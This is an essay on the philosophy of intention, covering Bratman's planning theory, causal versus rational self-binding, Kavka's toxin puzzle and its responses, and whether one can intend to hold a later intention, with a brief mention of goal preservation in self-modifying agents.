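# Can a present plan bind a future intention, and does it keep an agent's goals stable when the agent can change itself?

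## Intentions, plans, goals and two ways of binding oneself

An intention is a state of mind that settles what a person will do. Philosophers of action ask what intentions are and when it is rational to form, keep or drop them. Decision theorists ask how an agent should choose when its later choices may not fit its present plan. Both groups have to work out how far a decision made today constrains the person who must carry it out, and whether it also protects the purpose behind it.

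On Monday Clara, who has a sore molar, decides to see the dentist on Friday afternoon. She now has a *future-directed intention*, an intention held now to act later. It belongs to a *plan*, a set of intentions for several times. On Monday the plan is mostly blank, because she has not picked a dentist or worked out how to get across town. The plan serves a *goal*, an end she pursues, which here is to stop the pain. That goal may in turn serve a *final goal*, one she pursues for its own sake, such as staying healthy. If on Wednesday she asks herself again whether to go at all, she *reconsiders*, which means she reopens a question that her intention had settled. If on Monday she also resolves not to let her nerves change her mind, she has a *second-order intention*, an intention about another intention.

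### Desires, predictions and goals

Clara would also like to see a film on Friday afternoon. She can reasonably want to do both, but once she knows that the times clash, she cannot rationally intend both. Michael Bratman, the Stanford philosopher whose account is the starting point for most of the later debate, emphasizes this contrast. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he adds that someone who intends an end must intend the means to it, while someone who merely desires an end need not. Intentions also control conduct in a way that desires need not. When Clara sees on Friday that it is time to leave, her intention will normally lead her at least to try to go. She can have a desire, even her strongest, without being committed to acting on it.

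An intention also doesn't have to rest on a judgment that one option is best. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options. If two dentists are equally good, Clara can pick one, and from then on she will plan around that one rather than the other.

Predictions also differ from intentions. Clara may predict that she will be nervous in the waiting room without intending to be. She should revise her predictions in light of evidence about Friday, and her intention to go in light of the reasons for and against going. But philosophers disagree about how separate intention and prediction are. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and many philosophers hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's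 *Intention* (2009) surveys their views. Bratman requires only that a rational person not intend an act while believing that she cannot perform it. How much belief an intention involves becomes important when someone has a motive to intend an act that she expects not to perform.

The line between intentions and goals is harder to draw. Bratman's test case, retold in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is a video game. An ambidextrous player has a gun in each hand and two targets, and wins by hitting either. If both targets are about to be hit at once, the game shuts down. The player shoots at both anyway, because this raises the chance of hitting one. Bratman argues that the player does not intend to hit both, since he knows that he cannot, and has no reason to intend to hit one rather than the other. Hitting each target is a goal that guides his shooting, but he does not intend it. Hugh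 McCann objected that this posits more intention-like states than necessary. On one alternative, the player does intend to hit each target, and other considerations can outweigh the demand that intentions be consistent. Even so, Clara can want good health for decades, and sometimes act for its sake, while intending nothing in particular about it this week. A norm that governs her intentions therefore does not automatically govern her final goals.

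### Why plans resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions in advance rather than decide on the day. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce when the moment to act comes. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. If Clara has settled on Friday, her sister can plan to collect the children and Clara can keep her heavy work for Thursday.

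Earlier intentions shape later decisions by posing problems and then ruling out some of the solutions. In Bratman's own example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules it out. He can still take a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for these two options. For his plans to guide him in this way, they must be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and he must settle on the means by the time he needs them.

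Intentions must also be fairly stable. Bratman argues this against Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present knowledge. If an intention were only that, any relevant new information would leave the matter as open as it was before the decision. Bratman instead distinguishes several kinds of news. Suppose Clara learns that the surgery has closed for good. She now believes that she cannot go there on Friday, so she has to reconsider. If she learns that the dentist is even better than she thought, she has no reason to reconsider. The interesting cases fall in between, such as when she learns that the fee is higher than she expected, though she can pay it, or when a friend mentions another clinic nearer home.

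In such a case, reconsidering might lead Clara to change her mind, but the change might not be worth the effort. She would have to think through the alternative, find new means and check it against everything she has already arranged around Friday afternoon. If the gain is too small to justify that effort, she does better not to reconsider. She also can't work out each time whether reconsidering would be worthwhile, because that calculation takes effort too. People rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run effect on what the person rationally wants, including the benefits of being someone with whom others (and she herself) can make plans. So Clara may reasonably act on Monday's intention even though she would reasonably have dropped it if she had reconsidered.

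This risks what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". He accused some utilitarians of adopting a rule for its good consequences, then following it even where they can see that breaking it would do more good. Bratman replies by limiting his theory. If it is obvious to Clara that she would do better to change course, even after counting the time and effort of reconsidering, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, then she must reconsider. The resulting stability is modest. It protects a plan against idle second thoughts and marginal gains, but not against a plainly better option. Bratman conjectured that the limit may not apply to someone designing a planning machine. A single reasoner would have to justify a habit by its results and then ignore the results of following it, but a designer can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run, whether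 or not it allows exceptions.

Even under the limited theory, an agent can have good reasons for a habit without having good reasons for a particular act that follows from it. If merely having decided to go gave Clara a further reason to go, a foolish decision could tip the balance in its own favour, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. If it gives her no reason, she has sound reasons for a habit that will sometimes make her act irrationally. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that the pragmatic case needs a supplement, namely that the norms on plans also track what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself, both at a time and over time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) illustrates self-governance over time with Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and cannot rank the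 values behind the two options. If he decides to stay and then switches, each choice expresses something he cares about, but he governs his life over time less than he would by sticking to his first decision. This account is persuasive when neither option is better, but it offers little to someone who now sees that her plan was a mistake. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and treat the supposed norms as a myth. In their view, any reasons to be consistent are just the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another.

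### Means-end coherence, and the exit through the end

The demand to fill in means must be stated exactly, because much depends on its form. Suppose the dentist's diary for Friday will be full by Monday evening. Clara intends to see the dentist on Friday, believes she will do so only if she now intends to ring the surgery, and does not intend to ring. This combination is *means-end incoherence*, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013).

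The belief has to be about the intention, not just the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that this will involve causing pain, yet she can coherently not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it. She does have to intend to use her instruments. The intention must also be necessary now. A first-year doctoral student who intends to get the degree need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, if she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. Likewise, Clara need not intend on Monday to catch any particular bus.

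There are two ways to turn this into a requirement:

- *Narrow scope:* if Clara intends the end, and believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends the means, then rationality requires her to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires Clara not to combine intending the end, having that belief, and failing to intend the means.

On the wide-scope version, she can comply in three ways. She can form the intention to ring, give up the belief (say, because she learns that the surgery sees patients without an appointment), or stop intending to see the dentist on Friday. The narrow version requires the first, which is a problem in some cases. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If what rationality requires is also what one ought to do, the narrow version implies that he ought to intend the murder. On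 the wide version, he can give up his intention to stay in power instead. John Broome and R. Jay Wallace defend the wide reading, and Bratman has adopted it too. Critics doubt that it captures the requirement properly, and its defenders have yet to explain why anyone has reason to be coherent as such, given that a person can become coherent by dropping the wrong attitude.

The wide reading belongs to *means-rationality* (taking the means that one's present ends require), so it leaves open whether to keep those ends. If Clara finds the thought of ringing tedious and drops the whole idea, she is then coherent. Any mistake she has made is either a failure of stability, because she reopened a settled question without good cause, or a failure of *ends-rationality* (choosing or revising one's ends for reasons), because she abandoned something she had good reason to pursue.

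### Ropes and reasons

Clara might not trust herself to go on Friday. She could pay a deposit that she will lose if she stays away, ask her brother to fetch her and ignore her excuses, or take a sedative that morning to prevent the fear. These are forms of *causal binding*, or precommitment, in which she removes or penalises later options, or alters herself, so that she will act as planned. *Rational binding* would mean that, even without such measures, her having formed the intention on Monday makes it irrational, other things equal, to intend or act otherwise on Friday.

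Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens, is the standard example of the causal kind of self-binding. Bratman calls it self-management and denies that it is self-governance, because the ropes work by blocking Ulysses' government of himself while the Sirens sing. A person who makes an ordinary plan, by contrast, at least implicitly supposes that it will be rationally permissible to carry it out when the time comes. Ropes work without this assumption, and they hold a person to a plan whether or not it is wise.

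People seem to use both methods without being told to. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which participants steered towards one of two equally desirable destinations in two-dimensional navigation games. Participants kept heading for their original choice after an unexpected drift had made it the worse one. They also avoided paths that would have left many futures open, which is causal binding on a very small scale. An agent driven purely by desire did neither. The perseverance is good evidence that human intentions resist reconsideration, but it doesn't show whether persevering was rational. By Bratman's standard, that depends on how much the participants lost by taking the detour, how obvious the loss was, and whether the habit is beneficial in general.

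Rational binding in particular faces an old doubt. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because whoever can make and repeal laws can free himself from them. More generally, he wrote, "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Hobbes was writing about legal obligation, and the idea may well be older than his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* reports that Rousseau treated it as a maxim of civil right. Kant raised the same difficulty for moral duties to oneself, and Marcus Singer turned it into an argument in 1959. As the encyclopedia's *Obligations to Oneself* presents it, a duty to someone gives that person a right, and whoever has a right can waive it. Someone with a duty to herself could therefore release herself from it, but nobody can release herself from a duty,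 so there are no duties to oneself. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, some reply that certain duties to oneself cannot be waived, and others reply that a duty can be real even though one could release oneself from it.

Applied to intentions, the doubt is that Clara has as much authority on Friday as she had on Monday, so she can cancel whatever she decided then. That is true, and Bratman would agree, since he holds that intentions are revocable. But it can still be irrational to drop an intention for no good reason, just as it can be irrational to believe something one is able to believe. Although Clara can cancel her plan for Friday, she cannot simply decide to remove the drawbacks of reconsidering it or the requirement that her attitudes fit together. Hobbes's remark therefore refutes the idea that an intention works like a command from an earlier self, but leaves open whether rationality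 favours keeping it. The remark doesn't apply to causal binding, because Ulysses cannot untie the ropes by changing his mind.

### Three questions to keep apart

In a thin sense, people intend to have later intentions all the time. When Clara decides on Monday to go on Friday, she expects to act because she will still intend to go when Friday comes, not because Monday's decision will move her directly. Bratman argues that she implicitly intends to go by way of that later intention. It is less clear that she could aim at the later intention itself, deciding on Monday what she will decide on Tuesday while leaving the decision to Tuesday.

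Bratman's theory gives qualified support to the claim that an intention rationally binds the later self when the agent has learned nothing important and the drawbacks of reconsidering would outweigh the benefits. The hard cases are those where the agent foresees from the start that she will have no reason to carry out the plan, or that her preferences will shift just when she has to act. In cases of temptation, Bratman also considers whether the agent would later regret giving in.

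Neither of these guarantees that the final goal stays in place. Clara could keep every intention she has about Friday and still, over the years, stop caring about her health. She could also make herself stop caring, if she had the means. *Self-modification* is when an agent changes its own goals, decision rule or program, and *goal preservation* is acting so that one's later self has the same final goals. Decision theorists often describe those goals by a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy them. According to a well-known argument, a rational agent would protect its final goals, since a later self without them would no longer pursue them. That argument depends on what the agent expects its later self to bring about, so it has to be defended separately from whatever makes it rational to keep an appointment.

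## The toxin puzzle: being paid to intend what one will have no reason to do

Clara decided to see the dentist because she wanted the treatment. Deciding early also had advantages, such as letting her sister plan for Friday, but she would have had a reason to go even without them. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a case in which every advantage comes from having the intention and none from carrying it out. Philosophers have since used the case to work out the limits on forming an intention.

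### The offer

Suppose an eccentric billionaire shows Clara a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but wouldn't endanger her life or do lasting harm. He will pay her one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that it works. She doesn't need to drink the toxin to get the money, and she may change her mind once she has it.

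| Time | What happens | What Clara has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| This evening | She signs the agreement | Form the intention to drink |
| Midnight | The scanner checks for the intention | Have the intention |
| By 10 a.m. | The money is in her account, or it is not | Nothing, since she can no longer affect the payment |
| Afternoon | The time for drinking comes | Leave the vial alone |

The billionaire forbids the obvious ways of making sure that Clara forms the intention. She may not give herself an outside incentive to drink, such as a promise to someone who would never release her from it, or an arrangement under which, if she fails to drink, her least favourite political party gets all her assets or a hitman kills her. Nor may she have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. These are all forms of causal binding, and an agent that could rewrite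 its own motives would have one more. The rules therefore leave Clara with only whatever binding force an intention has by itself. Kavka adds that a promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, and she does not.

Clara first plans to intend to drink, collect the million and pour the toxin away. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she is planning not to drink, and the scanner will find no intention to drink. So she resolves to drink it after all, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Then she notices that drinking can't affect whether she gets the money, because that will be settled by the afternoon. She would do better to intend tonight to drink and change her mind in the morning, but that is the plan she started with. Someone who plans to change her mind tomorrow does not intend tonight to drink tomorrow; at most,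 Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink.

Clara might try to convince herself that drinking the toxin matters. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty based on a forecast of the player's choice, so the choice is evidence of whether the money is already there. If earlier winners of the billionaire's prize were exactly those who later drank, Clara could likewise treat drinking as evidence that she had won. Kavka rules this out by stipulating that she is the first to receive the offer, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, she can only grit her teeth and repeat that she will drink the toxin.

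### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle consists of three claims, each of which is plausible alone:

- Clara has overwhelming reason to intend, at midnight, to drink the toxin tomorrow.
- Anyone with overwhelming reason to intend a simple act that she is able to perform can form that intention.
- If Clara is clear-headed and keeps to the rules, she cannot form the intention to drink.

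The first two imply that the third is false. Fear of the toxin doesn't explain the difficulty, because Clara would gladly drink it if drinking it earned her the money.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, quantifies the first claim. Let *M* be the value of the money and *T* the cost of the illness, and let the detector be fallible. In the simplest version of his model, where the detector is right with probability *p* whatever the agent intends, intending to drink is worth *pM* − *T* and not intending is worth (1 − *p*)*M*. Intending is therefore better whenever (2*p* − 1)*M* is greater than *T*. If the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, any accuracy above 55 per cent is enough. Subtracting *T* assumes that whoever intends to drink will drink. Even so, Wapner finds that a rational person cannot take the best option in the model, because she knows that on the day she will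 have no reason to drink. He also points out that a real experiment could use an imperfect detector, but he knows of no such experiment. The third claim therefore rests on reflection about the case, not on data about what people do.

Kavka gives up the second claim. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, and that they are "only partly volitional". If they were commands to oneself, Clara could issue one at midnight. But a person cannot intend an act that she has no reason to perform, at least when she has substantial reasons against it, just as she cannot believe something because she has been offered money to believe it.

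Kavka came to this view through nuclear deterrence. A state might do best to intend to retaliate if attacked, since the intention could prevent the attack, even though retaliating once deterrence had failed would only kill more people. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, the intention to drink is unconditional. Kroon (2004), in *Just Imagine*, takes Kavka to hold that in both cases intending is the rational option but no fully rational agent can take it. Kroon rejects this for the toxin and gives up the third claim instead. He argues that a rational agent can form the intention through an "imaginative preconstruction" of it, and compares this to how someone afraid of heights might resolve to make a bungy jump. But a person who jumps to overcome her fear has a reason to jump, and it is hard to see what comparable reason Clara could have to drink the toxin.

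### Believing that one will not do it

Perhaps Clara cannot intend to drink because she is sure that she won't. Philosophers have proposed several belief constraints of this kind, including that a person cannot intend to do something while believing that she will not, or probably will not, do it. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) settles on a weaker constraint. Setting unconscious intentions aside, a person cannot intend an act while convinced that she will not even try to perform it. Clara knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She is therefore convinced that she won't even try to drink, so she cannot intend to under either constraint.

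Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that a person can intend to do something while fully believing that she won't do it. If so, the stronger constraint is false, though the one about trying may still hold. A more serious difficulty is that people ordinarily change their predictions by deciding. Clara may have believed on Sunday that she would put off the dentist for another month, but deciding on Monday to go gave her grounds to believe otherwise. Why can't she also decide to drink, and so come to believe that she will? The natural answer is that she expects to drop the decision before the afternoon, because she will have every reason to. Her conviction that she won't drink then depends on what she knows about her reasons. The belief constraint may well be true, but it doesn't explain how those reasons lead to that conviction.

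### The wrong kind of reason

A second explanation begins with the reward. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, introduces the idea through belief in God. Anselm offered what he took to be evidence that God exists, while Pascal argued that believing would benefit the believer. Even someone who accepts both arguments will find it much harder to believe directly because of Pascal's. Pascal's argument also doesn't make the belief more rational as a belief or bear on whether it is true. Philosophers call evidence the right kind of reason for belief and a benefit of believing the wrong kind. Most explain the difference by saying that evidence is *object-given*, because it bears on what is believed, while a benefit is *state-given*, because it concerns only what is gained by being in the state of believing.

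For intentions, this means that the right reasons for intending an act are the reasons for and against the act itself. The million dollars is a reward for Clara's state of mind at midnight and gives her no reason to drink, so it is a reason of the wrong kind. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, treats the toxin case as a standard example of such a reason. He notes that some philosophers deny that the money is a reason to intend at all, which would mean rejecting the first of the three claims. He sets the dispute aside as too complicated to settle in passing.

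Other philosophers defend state-given reasons for intending. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, collects several of their examples. Randolph Clarke and James Morauta point out that someone may decide now between two courses of action so that she can stop thinking about the matter and get on with important work. Thomas Pink describes a person who picks the intention she expects to hold most firmly, so that what she does later will match what she intends now. David Gauthier describes a person who intends to return a favour because only that intention will get her help now. In each case the benefit comes from having the intention, yet forming it seems possible and even sensible.

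Schroeder's own counterexample concerns reasons *not* to intend. He is wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow, and he will get more information before he has to decide. The prospect of more information is a good reason to form no intention yet, but it doesn't count for or against driving. By the usual marks it is a reason of the right kind, although it bears on the intention and not on the action intended. *How Reasons Bear on Intentions* (2013) uses Anscombe's account of practical reasoning to argue that the case doesn't establish Schroeder's conclusion. Even if Schroeder is right, a reason to wait is very different from a reason to commit oneself to something painful.

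The examples from Clarke, Morauta and Pink show that a state-given benefit can still be useful in deliberation. But these cases are easier than the toxin puzzle. If Clara chooses between two good restaurants tonight so that she can stop thinking about dinner, she has some reason to eat at whichever she picks. Gauthier's case is closer to the toxin puzzle, and therefore more disputed, because the agent may later only lose by returning the favour.

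Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, builds on this difference. She argues that three common replies fail: that state-given reasons are not real reasons for intending, that a person can intend only what she sees some reason to do, and that intending involves believing that one will act. People often intend things that they have some reason against. Given a state-given reason, they can also intend things that they have no particular reason to do. But they apparently cannot form an intention for a state-given reason when they have reasons against the act, and Semerani thinks this is what needs explaining. Suppose Clara were offered the money for intending to drink a glass of tap water instead of the toxin. She would have no reason to drink that particular glass, but she could surely decide to drink it and collect the money, because she would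 have no motive to back out in the afternoon.

### Ted, who can win the money

Mele tries to construct someone who could win under the billionaire's rules. He adds the condition that the winner must be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the toxin the next day. This excludes a person with a heroic commitment to honouring whatever intentions she forms. She might well intend to drink, but her commitment would then give her a reason to do so.

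Mele first considers a trick in which Fred arranges for the toxin to end up in his afternoon tea and for himself to forget about it. At midnight, Fred can intend to drink the toxin unintentionally with his tea the next day. He wins nothing, because he breaks the rule against forgetting. His case still shows that a person can intend to do something without having a reason to do it, so Mele rejects the claim that all intentions rest on reasons for the intended act.

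Ted can intend to drink the toxin without breaking the rules of the billionaire's offer. An evil genius is determined that Ted will drink any non-fatal toxin that comes near him, by trickery if necessary, and Ted knows from experience that he cannot escape. Ted doesn't mind whether he drinks on purpose or by accident. He loses an intention only by deliberately abandoning it, which he would do only for a reason. When the billionaire makes the offer, Ted sees that he will drink the toxin in any case, so he may as well intend to. He settles on drinking it at 12:01 p.m. in his kitchen, stirred into a milk shake. Although he will have no reason to drink it, he will keep the intention because abandoning it would not spare him the illness.

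Mele argues that someone can intend to do what will happen regardless. Ted doesn't control whether he drinks, but he does control whether he drinks intentionally. Rudy-Hiller supports this with a less fantastic example. Laura has Tourette syndrome and can tell, during a dull talk in a crowded room, that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain some sense of control. She would have cursed anyway, but because she decided to, she curses intentionally.

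Mele assesses Ted's rationality stage by stage. Forming the intention is rational, because it earns a million dollars with no added downside. Once the money is in the bank, Ted has no reason to keep the intention or to drop it, so keeping it is neither rational nor irrational. Whether drinking the toxin is rational depends on what counts as having a reason. Suppose Sam could win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel but knows that he cannot swim. If there is no reward for trying, he arguably has no reason to swim it. By the same standard, Ted has no reason to avoid the toxin, since he knows that he cannot avoid it. On a looser standard, he does have a reason to avoid it, but trying to would be pointless.

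Mele concludes that Ted differs from ordinary people because they are convinced that they won't even try to drink, and he is not. But Ted's case doesn't refute Kavka's qualified claim, that one cannot intend an act without a reason for it *at least when one has substantial reasons against it*, because Ted has no reason against drinking on the standard Mele uses for Sam. Like the glass of water, Ted's case suggests that the obstacle for Clara is her good reason not to drink, and the opportunity she will have to act on it.

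### Explaining an act without justifying it

Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win but thinks Mele's analysis does not go far enough. He distinguishes *normative* reasons, which justify an act, from *motivating* reasons, which explain it by what moved the agent. For example, a motive can explain a terrible crime without justifying it. According to his Motivating-Explanatory Reason Principle (MERP), an agent cannot intend now to do something later if she believes she will then have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it intentionally.

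The principle requires only that the agent not believe she will find the plan unintelligible when the time comes, so she doesn't have to look for an explanation of every plan. It also allows weak-willed people, and people who knowingly pursue something bad, to form intentions they don't think are justified. In Rudy-Hiller's view, an agent who forms an intention knows that she will have to carry it out herself and will still be able to check whether it makes sense to her. She therefore cannot adopt a plan that she expects to find unintelligible.

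According to Rudy-Hiller, Ted's motivating reason is that he intends to drink and has no reason to revoke the intention. An ordinary person would have no such reason, would know this in advance, and so would be convinced that she won't even try. Rudy-Hiller therefore regards MERP as the more basic constraint and Mele's belief about trying as its consequence. Because he claims only that the intention explains Ted's drinking, he avoids the bootstrapping problem, in which a foolish decision creates its own justification.

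Rudy-Hiller grants that people sometimes act from sheer wilfulness, doing a thing merely because they decided to. If Clara still had the intention tomorrow afternoon, she could explain her drinking in the same way, with the intention as its own motive. The difference between her and Ted therefore has to lie in the other half of his explanation, that he has no reason to revoke his intention, since Clara knows she will have a reason to revoke hers.

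We can then state the limit on forming intentions without choosing between Mele and Rudy-Hiller. Someone thinking clearly cannot settle on an act if she foresees that, before the time comes, she will have good reason to abandon it, will be free to, and will do so. This explains why Ted and the drinker of tap water can win and Clara can't, and why a hitman would help Clara by giving her a reason not to back out.

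### Forming an intention as a move in a decision tree

A standard decision tree assigns a payoff to each history, meaning each full sequence of choices and chance events. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, argue that this is too coarse when an intention has effects of its own. They use Bratman's example of two bombers who will both kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber intends to kill them to frighten the enemy. Strategic Bomber aims at the munitions plant next door and merely foresees their deaths. Only Terror Bomber is likely to be prosecuted for the killings, so the same history can have different payoffs depending on the bomber's intention.

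To capture this, van Hees and Roy replace the ordinary payoff π(*h*) of a history *h* with ρ(*h*, *p*), the payoff of reaching *h* by following plan *p*. A plan *p* has "autonomous consequences" if ρ(*h*, *p*) differs from ρ(*h*, *p′*) for some other plan *p′* that involves the same actions along *h*. The two plans differ only in what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. For example, if the school had been empty, Strategic Bomber would still have bombed, but Terror Bomber would not have.

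In the toxin puzzle, the agent also chooses whether to form the intention, so Van Hees and Roy add that choice to the tree. Clara first chooses whether to form the intention to drink, and if she forms it, she later chooses whether to drink. Van Hees and Roy require that her plan have the highest payoff available, and that if it includes forming an intention to do something, it also include doing it. Forming the intention and not drinking has the highest payoff, but that plan is inconsistent because it breaks the second requirement. Forming the intention and drinking is consistent but pays less, and not forming the intention pays least.

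They prove that the conflict is general. For any tree in which an agent can form an intention to do one thing and later choose between that and something else, one can assign payoffs so that no set of intentions satisfies all their requirements. This is done by rewarding only the histories in which the agent forms the intention and then does the other thing. The proof assumes ideal agents with full information, so nobody changes her mind because of a surprise. It identifies exactly which two demands of rationality conflict. But because the model treats forming an intention as a move like any other, it cannot explain why Clara cannot make that move.

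### If she has the intention after midnight

Suppose Clara does acquire the intention, because she misreads the agreement and thinks that the money depends on drinking. At midnight the scanner detects a genuine intention. At ten the next morning she sees the million in her account, rereads the agreement and realises that she doesn't have to drink. On Bratman's theory she should now reconsider, because she has learned something important.

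It is harder to say what Clara should do if she somehow has the intention and learns nothing new after midnight. Bratman's modest kind of stability allows an agent to drop an intention when another option is plainly better, as avoiding a day of pointless pain is. He also holds, as Rudy-Hiller reports, that a person can rationally form an intention for the benefits of having it only if she expects that carrying it out will be rational and that she won't later regret having stuck to it. Gilbert Harman's principle that one may keep an intention unless one has a special reason to drop it would help Ted, but Clara has such a reason.

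Yet the puzzle doesn't prove that Clara should drop the intention. The argument that she can't form it depends on the assumption that a rational person would abandon it by the afternoon. If drinking were rational, she could foresee at midnight that she would drink, and so could intend to. Gauthier holds that drinking is rational because it belongs to the best plan open to her. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises both Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who also thinks that a rational agent can win the money. The two sides disagree over whether the advantages of having adopted a plan can justify a later step that brings no advantage by itself. The toxin puzzle cannot settle this, since each side will describe Clara's afternoon differently.

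## Deciding on Monday what to intend on Tuesday

Intending to intend to drink the toxin would not win Clara the billionaire's money. But intending to have a later intention might be useful in other circumstances. Suppose that on Monday Clara intends to resign from her job on Friday. Her manager has invited her to lunch on Tuesday, and she knows he will try to talk her out of resigning. Can she also intend, on Monday, that on Tuesday she will intend to resign?

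The answer depends partly on what she expects to happen at lunch. She may expect to keep her mind made up, so that Monday's intention lasts, or she may expect her manager to say things that make her reconsider and decide again. Intending to keep an intention is different from intending to reach a particular conclusion, and most objections to second-order intentions apply only to the latter.

### One intention or two

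John Searle, Myles Brand, Bratman, Mele and Elisabeth Pacherie all distinguish intentions for the future from intentions for the present. Brozzo (2021) calls their accounts *Dual Theories* in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. On these accounts, the intention Clara forms on Monday is an intention for the future, which she uses to make her plans. Just before she hands over her letter on Friday, she acquires an intention for the present, which triggers her movements and sustains them until she has finished. Mele thinks this new intention inherits its content from the old one. Searle and Pacherie think it is more detailed, so that on Monday Clara intends to resign and on Friday she intends to push this envelope across this desk.

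Brozzo argues that nobody needs the second kind of intention. Suppose someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. If she can keep track of time, she will realise when the ten minutes are up and say "I intend to raise my arm now". She is expressing the same intention in new words, and it can now move her because she knows what time it is. Desires work the same way. A person who wants to keep a three o'clock appointment sets off when she believes it is nearly three, and philosophers don't posit a special "executive desire" to explain this.

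If the later intention is more detailed, Brozzo accepts that it is a distinct intention but denies that it is a different kind of thing. She uses Brian O'Shaughnessy's example of a swimmer who decides on Monday to cross the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. If that intention expired when the swimmer entered the water, she would have no motive to keep going and might as well join her friends in the boat. So an intention for the future also sustains the action. Her more detailed intention to swim breaststroke is also part of her planning, because it settles which stroke to use, and she may have to reopen that question if she tires sooner than she expected. Davidson also held that the same kind of intention is present before and during an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that almost everything people do takes time, so someone who has begun an action still has later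 parts of it ahead of her. When Clara has printed her letter but not delivered it, the delivery is still ahead of her, much as it was on Monday.

Neither account requires anything to happen on Tuesday. If nothing disturbs Clara, she will still intend to resign then because she has intended it since Monday. The accounts differ over Friday, when dual theorists think a new intention takes over from the intention for the future, just before she acts. On their view, Monday's intention works by leading to another one, so anyone who plans ahead relies on an intention she does not yet have. Bratman's claim that Clara implicitly intends to act by way of a later intention then describes a relation between two states. If Brozzo is right, there need be only one state, and intending to have the later intention amounts to intending to keep the present one.

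But a single intention can explain what Clara intends on Tuesday only if it lasts until then. Richard Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that a person who fully reconsiders a resolution suspends it, because she withdraws the commitment that she and others had been planning around. If Clara fully reconsiders over lunch, she will have to commit herself again before she intends anything about Friday. Her Monday aim of having that intention on Tuesday would then have been aimed at a decision she had yet to make.

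### Whether to intend and whether to act

Suppose Clara asks herself on Monday whether to intend, on Tuesday, to resign. She will probably think about her salary, her manager's temper and the other jobs she could get, which are considerations for and against resigning. Nishi Shah argued in 2008 that the question whether to intend an act always gives way to the question whether to do it. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because the person looks through the intention to the act. Belief seems to work similarly, since someone who wonders whether to believe that it is raining looks out of the window. According to Rudy-Hiller, Shah is among those who conclude that reasons for forming an intention must be reasons for acting as intended.

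This creates a dilemma for Clara's second-order intention. If she thinks on Monday that she should resign, she can simply intend to resign, and intending to intend it on Tuesday looks redundant. If she doesn't think so, she can want the Tuesday intention only for the benefits of having it. Perhaps a recruiter who helps only people who have already decided to leave will phone on Tuesday. Clara would then be trying to acquire an intention regardless of whether resigning is worthwhile, and she would have to induce it in herself as she might induce it in somebody else.

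Intending on Monday to intend something on Tuesday is not always redundant. Brozzo compares two concertgoers. One intends to go to a concert and settles on travelling by horse-drawn carriage, while the other intends to go by carriage or not at all. Only the first has a separate commitment to getting to the concert, because he would still go if the carriage broke down. Similarly, if Clara would be content to waver on Tuesday as long as she resigned on Friday, then she was merely expecting to intend on Tuesday to resign. But if her team needs a definite answer on Tuesday and she would make an effort to have one ready, she is committed both to resigning on Friday and to having her mind made up on Tuesday, and neither commitment is redundant.

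Rudy-Hiller gives examples of benefits that come from having an intention, such as a mind free for other work, and these count against Shah's restriction on reasons. They give less support to second-order intentions, because the person in them forms an intention now for the sake of its benefits, rather than intending to form one tomorrow. In any case, transparency is a claim about how people make up their minds. If Clara has already decided to resign by thinking about resigning, she can want to preserve that decision without reconsidering whether to resign.

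### Deciding to decide

Thomas Pink reaches a similar conclusion by asking what decisions are for. In *The Psychology of Freedom* (1996), he argues that deciding is something people do freely, and that their freedom of action depends on it. He opposes a tradition going back to Hobbes, who thought a man free if nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do. In the chapter *Decision-making and freedom* (1996), Pink objects that people ordinarily suppose they could have acted otherwise only because they could have decided otherwise.

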